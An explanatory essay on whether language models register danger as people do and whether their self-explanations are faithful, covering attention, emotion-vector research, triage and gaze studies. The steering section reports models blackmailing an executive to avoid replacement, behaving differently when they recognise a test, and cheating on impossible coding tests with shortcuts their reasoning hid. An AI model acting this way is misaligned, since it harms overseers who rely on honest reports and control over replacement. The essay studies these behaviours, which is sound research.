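# Whether language models notice threat and salience as people do, and what their explanations of their own attention are worth

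## Threat, salience, attention and self-report in people and in language models

Large language models write text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. People use them to condense long documents, which means leaving most of the original out. Suppose a doctor gives a model a twelve-page patient record and asks for a half-page summary. According to page four, penicillin once sent the patient into anaphylactic shock. The summary covers the current infection, the blood results and the discharge plan, but omits the allergy. When the doctor asks why, the model replies that it concentrated on information relevant to the present admission.

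The reply sounds reasonable, although few facts matter more than a penicillin allergy when a patient has an infection. It also leaves three questions open. Did the model register the allergy, meaning that the numbers it computed while processing the record marked the allergy as a danger? If so, why did the summary omit it? And does the explanation give the actual reason for the omission? The model might have registered the danger and still omitted it. Or it might have registered nothing and then, when the doctor asked about the allergy, produced a fluent reason for a decision it never made. The doctor cannot tell which happened from the summary and the reply alone.

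A *threat* is something in the input that signals serious harm to a person or to the system's task. *Salience* is how strongly an item stands out or counts as important, and researchers measure it by what a person or a model notices, keeps or mentions. The allergy is plainly a threat, but it may not be salient because it takes up only six words in twelve pages.

### How people prioritise threats

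*Selective attention* is the human capacity to process some things at the expense of others, and psychologists have long argued that it favors danger. In the classic experiment, reported in *Emotion drives attention* (Öhman, Flykt and Esteves, 2001), people looked at grids of pictures in which one might differ from the rest, either a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms, or the reverse. They found the snakes and spiders faster. Extra pictures slowed the search for a flower or mushroom, as expected if people check pictures one by one, but each added only about 3 milliseconds to the search for a snake or spider. Öhman and colleagues inferred that people search the whole grid for snakes and spiders at once. In *Detecting the Snake in the Grass* (2008), LoBue and DeLoache report that preschoolers also picked out a snake among eight other pictures faster than a flower, frog or caterpillar.

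It is much less certain that threat itself causes the advantage. In a grid of flowers, the snake is the only threat, but it is also the only animal, and a later team found that harmless animals also stood out among plants. In *Appraising the role of visual threat in speeded detection and classification tasks*, Yue and Quinlan (2015) avoided this problem by placing cats and dogs, half of them snarling, among photographs of birds. In their first experiment, with 24 students, the snarling animals kept an advantage. In a nine-picture display, people took 1,056 milliseconds to detect a threatening cat and 1,297 to detect a harmless one. The researchers then matched the photographs more closely for pose and prominence of facial features. The advantage shrank, and in a second task, which asked people whether the animal was a cat or a dog, they did better with the harmless ones. Yue and Quinlan attributed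 the remaining effects to deciding and responding rather than searching.

There is respectable evidence on the other side. In *Breaking Snake Camouflage* (2016), people watched images of animals emerge gradually from visual noise, with brightness and contrast roughly equal across the pictures. They detected snakes more accurately than other animals while the images were still hard to make out, and the researchers argue that simple features such as colour or posture cannot explain this. *Moving spiders do not boost visual search in spider fear* (2024) also reports faster search for snakes than for neutral targets, but favours a perceptual explanation, since snakes are visually simpler than spiders and participants did not find snakes more frightening.

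*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (Zsido, Hout and colleagues, 2024) is the sharpest challenge to the idea that people notice threats first. Earlier studies typically showed four to nine neatly arranged pictures and included a threat in at least half of the trials. Zsido and colleagues scattered 32 objects over the screen, made the target appear in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tested 224 people in two preregistered experiments. People found snakes more slowly than rabbits in the first experiment and missed them more often than rabbits in the second. They missed targets of every kind, including snakes, more often when targets were rare.

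However, these people knew what they were looking for, which is different from being surprised by a snake. The results therefore limit the claim about threat but don't refute it. People do find some threatening things faster in sparse, orderly displays, partly because of how those things look, but nobody has shown that this is a general law of human vision. The same kind of confound can affect tests of language models. "Anaphylaxis" names a danger but is also a rare word, so a model that always keeps it in a summary may be responding to its rarity.

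Detecting something quickly is also different from giving it more weight in judgement. *Negativity bias* is the tendency to give bad things more weight than equally large good things. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, give the example that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a good meal, while no amount of good food makes a plate of cockroaches appetising. They distinguish several forms of the bias. A loss feels stronger than a gain of the same size, dread of a bad event grows more steeply as the event approaches than eagerness for a good one, people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts, and people describe bad things in finer detail than good ones. Other qualities besides badness may also affect what people notice. *Foraging through emotions* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which highly arousing stimuli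 attract attention, and describes experiments in which both happy and angry faces were easier to find among neutral faces.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux also distinguishes detecting a threat from feeling afraid. In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), he argued that circuits running through the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, detect threats and set off defensive reactions such as freezing and a racing heart. On his account, they can do this without conscious fear, which arises when cortical systems interpret what is happening in the body and the surroundings. Part of his evidence is that people can show amygdala activity and bodily reactions to a threatening picture they deny having seen. Critics such as Michael Fanselow reply that a single fear system produces both the reactions and the feeling, and that separating them disconnects animal research from the anxiety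 disorders it aims to treat.

Researchers can use the distinction without settling that argument. They can ask whether a language model detects a danger, and whether the detection changes what it writes, while leaving aside whether it feels anything. The human cases also show that what a system reports detecting can differ from what it detected. A model's statement that a passage was "concerning" is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything when it processed the passage.

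### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. A transformer splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. The model uses the last token's activations from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

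For the attention step the model derives three shorter lists from each token's activations: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value is the content that a match passes on. The whole step fits into one formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive *attention weights* that add up to one.

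This example uses invented numbers to compute the step for "allergy" in the three tokens "severe", "penicillin" and "allergy", with d set to 4. Multiplying the query for "allergy" by each token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products for each key gives scores of 2, 6 and 4.

| Token | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
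| penicillin | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| allergy | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

The output is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (0, 0), or about (0.9, 6.7). The model transforms this output further and adds the result to the activations of "allergy", which now carry information about which drug the allergy concerns. Every layer runs many of these calculations, called *attention heads*, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

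In models of this kind, the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. The model stores every token's keys and values at each layer, and the computation at later tokens uses them at the same layer. It cannot use the earlier queries, the attention weights, or the probabilities from which the model picked its earlier words. The final layer's output affects the rest of the text only through the word the model picked.

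If the doctor asks the question in the same conversation, the keys and values for page four are still stored, and they may well encode that the allergy was dangerous. If the doctor instead pastes the record and the summary into a new conversation, the model computes new keys and values, which can differ because the surrounding text is different. In either case, the model cannot look up the attention weights it gave the allergy while writing the summary. Those weights do leave indirect traces, because each layer's mixtures help shape the next layer's keys and values. Whether a model's explanation uses these traces is an empirical question, and some theorists doubt that a model can explain itself at all.

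### Whether attention weights explain outputs

Attention weights are not a machine version of human selective attention, despite the shared name. People can attend to only a limited amount at once, so when absorbed in one task they can miss a conspicuous object in plain view. A transformer processes every token of the patient record in every layer, whatever the weights, and a token that gets little weight in one head may get a great deal in another.

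A large weight also doesn't show that a word mattered. In the table above, "allergy" receives almost a quarter of the weight but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. In the higher layers, the activations at each position already contain information from other positions, so a heavy weight on "noted" could be how information about the allergy reaches the summary.

Researchers have nevertheless often presented attention weights as explanations of what a model did, and in 2019 a dispute began over this practice. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined text classifiers and question-answering models that added attention to an older, recurrent design. They found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, which estimate how much the output would shift if the numbers representing that word changed slightly.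 They could also often construct a very different set of weights that left the model's output almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights go with the same answer, neither can be treated as the reason for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each example, which does not show that any trained model would behave that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter found it harder to train whole models to give the same answers with different weights, and those weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. On some of the datasets, a model with equal weights did about as well as one with learned weights, so those datasets could not test whether attention explains a model's output. They also rejected the demand for a unique explanation, because an output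 may have more than one adequate account.

More recent work makes the dispute partly a matter of measurement. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say that a piece of the input influenced a response if removing it makes the response less probable. Testing this directly requires running the model again for every removal, so their method learns from a sample of removals how much weight to give each attention head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they blocked random sets of tokens 32 times and recorded how the probability of the response changed. They then fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted those changes as well as possible. For a new text, the method uses only the attention weights and the fitted coefficients, without any removals.

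In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was given a report on an American football game and asked how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. One head put high weights on the three distances that the model went on to list, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging across all heads, a common practice, makes the weights from heads like the first hard to distinguish from the rest, and it predicted the effects of removal quite badly for Phi-3.5-mini. The learned combination did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text, and it still worked when the researchers fitted the coefficients on a general collection of instructions instead of on the specific task.

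So attention weights contain evidence about influence, provided that someone has first intervened on the input to check which heads' weights reflect it. This does not fully support either side of the 2019 dispute, but it counts against reading explanations directly from a picture of the raw weights. It also helps less with omissions, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain text that a model wrote, and an omission leaves no text to explain. One could delete the allergy from the record and measure whether the summary becomes more or less probable. But a change near zero would fit either a model that never registered the allergy or one that registered it and did not use it in the summary.

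### How well people know their own reasons

People are unreliable witnesses to the causes of their own choices, which is a reason for caution about the natural alternative of asking the model for its reasons, as one would ask a human assistant. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case for this. In one study, 52 shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when they asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

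In another study, students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to prompt particular answers in a later task. Memorising "ocean" and "moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall most of the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

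Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by applying a theory, often one shared by those around them, about what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by observing what caused it. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described gave much the same account as the participants. If the participants had been observing the causes of their behaviour, they should have known something the outsiders did not.

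Researchers have raised serious objections to this conclusion. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that participants in many such experiments see only one version of the situation, so they cannot compare versions as the experimenter does to find the cause. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report quite accurately on what is in their short-term memory, for instance when they think aloud while solving a problem, and go wrong mainly when someone asks afterwards for a reason they never had in mind. The evidence against self-reports is strongest for answers to "why" questions asked after the event, like the one the doctor put to the model.

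In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices that they had not made. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the *rejected* photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers counted those who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. In most other cases, participants explained the choice without hesitation. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face in their hand. One man, for example, praised the earrings of a woman he had turned down in favour of one who wore none. The researchers rated the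 explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no real difference between those for swapped choices and those for genuine ones.

This effect, *choice blindness*, shows that people can explain a choice they never made with as much detail and confidence as one they did make. It does not prove that people invent all their reasons, since the choices were trivial and the experimenter had misled participants about what they had picked. But it does mean that a detailed, confident explanation is not necessarily true. This applies at least as much to language models, which learn how to explain things largely from text that people wrote.

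### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, sets out the terms that researchers who study explanations of model behaviour use for this gap. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it coherent and convincing. The two properties vary independently. The man with the earrings gave a plausible explanation that could not be faithful, while an accurate list of the attention heads and numerical values behind a summary would be faithful but would not persuade doctors. Sun notes that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation is harmful because it gives users unjustified confidence and hides the actual fault.

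Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly and compare them with its explanation. The most common workaround is the *counterfactual test*, which changes one feature of the input and checks whether the output changes. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) applied it to written explanations by inserting a word into the input. If the insertion flips the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the word. The stocking study followed the same logic, since position affected the shoppers' choices but their explanations left it out. Later versions of the test also count shifts in the probability of an answer, or change a whole concept instead of a single word.

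Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), as Sun reports, argue that the counterfactual test measures only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanations fit its answers across different inputs. It does not show that the computation behind the explanation is related to the computation behind the answer. A model could mention the inserted word because it looks out of place, as an outsider might when guessing what mattered. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, since it identifies a specific influence that the explanation left out. Researchers have tried to compare the two computations more directly, either by checking which parts of the input drive the answer and which drive the explanation, or by altering the model's internal activations and observing the effect on both. These methods require assumptions about which activations matter.

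## Whether models register danger: a rising drug dose, a triage test and human gaze

A summary that omits an allergy cannot show whether the model registered the allergy. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's activations while it processes a text about something dangerous. The most detailed attempt comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that correspond to particular emotions, including "afraid" and "calm". If the "afraid" pattern strengthens as a described situation becomes more dangerous, that is evidence that the model registers the danger.

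### Finding a pattern for fear

The researchers began with 171 emotion words and 100 everyday topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. For each combination of emotion and topic, Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, making 205,200 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, because otherwise they might have found only a pattern for a word such as "afraid". A story about fear had to convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue or setting.

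They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations at each layer. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions:

v(afraid) = m(afraid) − m(all)

The result is an *emotion vector*. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and the fear stories averaged (5, 3) while all the stories together averaged (3, 3). The vector for "afraid" would be (2, 0), because the fear stories differ from the overall average only in the first number. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people in awkward situations.

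Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce it, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. They could then measure how closely the activations at any token of a new text matched the direction of each emotion vector. One such measure, *cosine similarity*, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

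Several checks suggest that the vectors track the emotions they are named after. In a large collection of documents unrelated to the stories, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The "afraid" vector directly raises the probability of words such as "panic" and "terror". The researchers also wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching vectors responded. In one message, someone is trying to break into the user's apartment and the user's phone is nearly dead.

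A failed attempt in the same study shows why the check on unrelated documents matters. The researchers trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It identified the right emotion out of fifteen in 39% to 83% of new dialogues of the same kinds, compared with about 7% by guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

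### The rising dose

The experiment most directly about danger used a message from a user who had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. The drug is safe in ordinary doses but can destroy the liver in large ones. The researchers changed only the number of milligrams and measured the activity of emotion vectors at the last token before the model's reply. Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became increasingly active and the "calm" vector less so.

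A word like "anaphylaxis" is both alarming and rare, so a model's reaction to it could be due to either. This design avoids that problem by keeping the wording the same, and the model has to combine a number with the drug's name to tell that anything is wrong.

In a second version, a cheerful user says the pain is gone and wants help getting more Tylenol, having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The two messages differ in a single digit. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the reply. The user expresses no fear in either message, so the vector cannot simply reflect the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation.

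Part of the "afraid" signal just before the reply may be preparation for writing a worried answer. In a separate test with eight other messages, readings at that position predicted the emotional tone of the coming reply (r = 0.87) much better than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). But a model can only prepare a more worried answer to 8,000 mg than to 1,000 mg if it has distinguished the two doses, so on either interpretation its activations responded to the degree of danger.

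Models may not register danger for long. The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, and the researchers found no vector that stays active the way a person stays shaken after bad news. In a twelve-page patient record, the "afraid" vector might rise at the penicillin allergy and fall a line later, long before the model starts on the summary. Later tokens could still draw on the stored keys and values, but they are not guaranteed to, so the summary could omit the allergy even if the model responded strongly to it.

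The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model gives danger priority over other content, because the message about Tylenol is one or two sentences long and the dose is the only thing in it that matters much. To test this, researchers would have to place the danger among other content that competes for a place in the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model feels afraid either. LeDoux would treat that as a separate matter, and Anthropic explicitly leaves it open.

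### Whether the vectors affect behaviour

A pattern can track danger without affecting what the model writes. To test for effects, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They expressed the strength as a fraction of the typical activation size at the layer being steered.

In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and each activity received a rating based on those choices, much as chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, those that were more active on preferred activities also tended to raise ratings more when added (r = 0.85).

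Other experiments tested behaviour that developers want to prevent. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. These results show that the vectors can change behaviour, but they don't indicate how the released version behaves, since it almost never blackmails in this scenario, apparently because it recognises it as a test.

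The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Raising the strength of steering with "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. A run steered towards desperation used a shortcut that worked on the test cases but would give wrong totals for other lists. Its reasoning trace showed no sign of desperation. An internal state can therefore change what a model does without appearing in the text, so reading a model's explanation may not reveal what influenced it.

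The results for the vectors closest to fear are more mixed. Adding "afraid" made the model harsher towards users who expressed doubtful beliefs. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then contained fewer moral reservations, which suggests that something like apprehension had been restraining it. These experiments show that emotion vectors can affect behaviour, but not that the "afraid" signal makes the model warn someone about an overdose. One could test that by subtracting "afraid" while the model processes the Tylenol message and checking whether its advice becomes less cautious.

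### Replications on open models

Anthropic did not release its code or stories, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so other researchers have repeated parts of the work on models with public weights. The most careful replication is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). It uses the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and followed every step Anthropic had disclosed.

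Much of the structure reappeared in Gemma. In both models, the emotion vectors differ mainly in *valence*, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Gemma's vector positions on this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. Claude's second axis was *arousal*, or how intense an emotion is. Gemma's correlation for arousal was 0.67, compared with Claude's 0.66, but this result appeared only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. In about two-thirds of random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer the second axis. Hollowell therefore does not count the arousal axis as replicated. This matters for research on danger because fear and sadness are both unpleasant and differ largely in arousal.

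Hollowell also found that some of this structure exists before the model does any processing. Gemma's initial numbers for each token already correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48, so the arrangement of the vectors partly reflects ordinary associations between words. Those associations cannot explain the Tylenol result, because "8" is no more frightening than "1" until the model combines it with the rest of the message.

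Hollowell also tested where the vectors are most active by running 47,274 documents through Gemma and finding the single token with the highest reading for each emotion. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. The figure for random directions was 66%, so the emotion vectors are better than chance at finding meaningful words. But among 148 top-ranked documents that contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only nine times. The fear vectors were also hard to tell apart. The top 20 passages for each of sixteen fear-related words made 320 entries but only 72 different peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages.

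The vectors still tended to be active across whole emotional passages, and each responded more strongly to its own stories than to ordinary text. A high reading can therefore show that a passage is frightening, but not which word made it so or what kind of fear it involves. Someone using such vectors on a patient record would probably find the right paragraph, but not the word "anaphylactic".

Hollowell worked alone, checked the stories without a second reader, and did no steering. The evidence on steering in open models is weaker. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion vectors changed behaviour in models of every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering also had side effects, such as Chinese words in the output of the multilingual Qwen models. A change in behaviour after steering therefore does not prove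 that a vector represents only one emotion.

*Gemotions*, a self-published project, tried the blackmail experiment on a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 86% of runs, which left little room for an increase. Adding "desperate" brought the rate to 89%, subtracting "calm" to 91%, and adding "calm" to 82%. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition, each rate has a standard error of about three to four percentage points, so even the largest gap could be due to chance. The project's summary nevertheless presents the changes as proof of a causal effect.

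Independent work thus supports the claim that models represent emotions in an orderly way, but provides much less support for the effects of steering. Neither Hollowell nor *Gemotions* repeated the Tylenol test, so the evidence of a graded response to danger still comes mainly from a company studying its own model.

### When the text names a danger and the advice ignores it

For someone in danger, the model's advice is what matters. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the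 message included a misleading remark, such as that a friend thought it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently decided which answers were right. They accepted only one level of urgency for half of the cases and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

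Among the cases with one right answer, the service did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was correct for 93.0% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks, but only 35.2% of those who could stay at home, whom it tended to send to a doctor unnecessarily. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

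Asthma accounted for 28 of these 33 errors. The 36-year-old patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with findings, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was slightly raised. This is worrying because people having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a rising level suggests that they are tiring. The service's explanation called the result "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then said that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it advised waiting a day or two.

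This differs from the allergy in the patient record. Here the response correctly described the danger in the input, but its recommendation did not reflect it. A test that only checked whether the response mentioned the warning sign would have scored it as a success.

Ramaswamy and colleagues say the explanations show how the failure happened, with the model identifying the warning sign and then rationalising it away. That assumes the explanations are faithful, which their own data give reason to doubt. When the researchers left out all the measurements, including the carbon dioxide, the service gave the same inadequate advice in 15 of 16 responses, compared with 13 of 16 when it had them. Its argument about the carbon dioxide therefore cannot have been necessary for the advice.

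The other emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes, shows the opposite pattern. When the case described only symptoms, all 16 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. When the researchers added laboratory results, 5 of 16 did not, and some of those 5 described normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. That explanation is more believable here because the added results did change the advice, but the researchers added several results at once and cannot say which mattered.

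Two scenarios are limited evidence about emergencies in general. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of the 128 responses underestimated the urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service handles classic emergencies well but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model has learned which diagnoses go with "emergency" and relies on the diagnosis more than on the patient's state. Forcing the service to choose one of four levels may also have worsened the results, since in ordinary use it could have advised seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to hospital at once if breathing became harder.

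In cases with two acceptable answers, misleading remarks raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, though nearly all recommendations made after such remarks were still acceptable.

The service's banner for people in crisis, which links to a suicide hotline, appeared in a stranger pattern. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across 14 versions of such cases, the banner appeared in only four, and it was less reliable for patients who had a method in mind than for one who did not. The banner is part of the platform, and a component separate from the language model may control it,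 so these failures are evidence about the product but not necessarily about what the model registered.

The researchers collected their responses over three days in January 2026, from a service running on a small version of GPT-5. Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 of 50 responses and recommended too little urgency in 4. The figures were 39 and 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 34 and 11 for Grok 4.1. The models that recognised all the signs more often also gave safer advice, but we can't tell from these totals whether the responses that missed a sign were the ones that recommended too little urgency. The two studies also used different questions, so ChatGPT-5.5's lower error rate doesn't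 prove that OpenAI has fixed the problem with asthma.

### Predicting where people look

Research on images seems to compare model and human attention more directly. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) showed ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses 33 pictures of streets, corridors, public spaces and green areas, for ten seconds each. Some pictures contained potential risks, such as vehicles or obstacles. The students expected to be asked afterwards which pictures they liked most and least, so they were not looking for hazards in particular. The researchers combined the students' gaze into one heatmap per picture, with higher values where they looked more.

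They then gave the pictures to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. It returned 20 to 25 weighted points for each picture, which the researchers blurred into a second heatmap. They compared the two maps with four measures. In the table, A is the model's map and H is the human one.

| Measure | What it captures | Value if the maps are unrelated | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
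| Pearson correlation | Whether A tends to be high where H is high, over all pixels | 0 | 0.515 |
| Normalised Scanpath Saliency | Average of (A − mean of A) ÷ standard deviation of A, over the pixels where people looked | 0 | 0.988 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Σ H log(H/A), with each map scaled to add up to 1 | No fixed value; 0 if the maps are identical | 1.766 |
| AUC-Judd | How well A separates pixels where people looked from the others | 0.5 | 0.806 |

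A correlation of 0.515 means that the model's map accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the human map (0.515² ≈ 0.27). The second score shows that the model's map was about one standard deviation above its own average where people looked. The divergence becomes large when people looked at something the model gave almost no weight. An AUC-Judd of 0.806 means that a pixel people looked at has a higher value in the model's map than a pixel they didn't look at about 81% of the time.

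Wang and Vallejo ran the same test on Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Claude, and all three did better than chance. Gemini Pro had the highest AUC-Judd, at 0.840, and Claude the lowest, at 0.779. The researchers call the results broadly consistent with negativity bias and suggest that GPT-4o partly captures the human tendency to prioritise risky regions.

That conclusion does not follow, because the prompt told the model to predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing. It also listed the regions that should receive the highest weights (faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text) and recommended a slight preference for the centre of the picture. The study therefore measures how well a model can predict human gaze when told what usually attracts it. A model could do well at this task without giving danger any priority in its other work, just as a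 person could do well without finding any of the hazards alarming.

The scores may not depend much on hazards either. People tend to look at faces and at the middle of a picture, so a map that ignored danger could still beat chance, the only baseline that Wang and Vallejo report. They did not label the pictures by level of risk, so they could not check whether the agreement was due to the dangerous parts. They acknowledge that testing for a bias would require neutral and risky versions of the same scene. It would also help to ask the model for a description of each scene in a sentence or two, instead of a gaze prediction, and see whether it mentions a hazard earlier or more often than a harmless object of similar size in the same place.

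### Retelling stories

Older research in which a model retells material comes closer to measuring the model's own priorities, because the model has to select what to keep. Each retelling becomes the source for the next, so small preferences add up. In such experiments, people tend to preserve threats better than neutral details. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave an early version of ChatGPT material that psychologists had previously used with people, and its retellings also favoured threat-related content.

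Unlike the Tylenol test and the gaze study, this is evidence that the model gives threats priority in its output, but it doesn't show why. The model may have kept the threats because it represented them as dangerous, or it may have reproduced a pattern from the human stories it learned from, in which threats seldom drop out of the plot.

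## Urgent findings left out of narrow radiology reports

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on another task. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes by the team in white. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, thumped her chest and left after nine seconds. Half of those counting missed her, according to *Failures of Awareness*, a chapter in the online textbook Noba.

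Experts miss things too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it, although many looked straight at it. Expertise seems to help only slightly. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item, a difference that could be due to chance.

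Radiologists can miss real abnormalities in the same way. In a later University of Utah study, the scans also showed a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. Diagnostic Imaging reported in *missing more than the gorilla in the reading room* that two-thirds of the radiologists missed the mass, one-third missed the lymph nodes, and years of experience made no difference.

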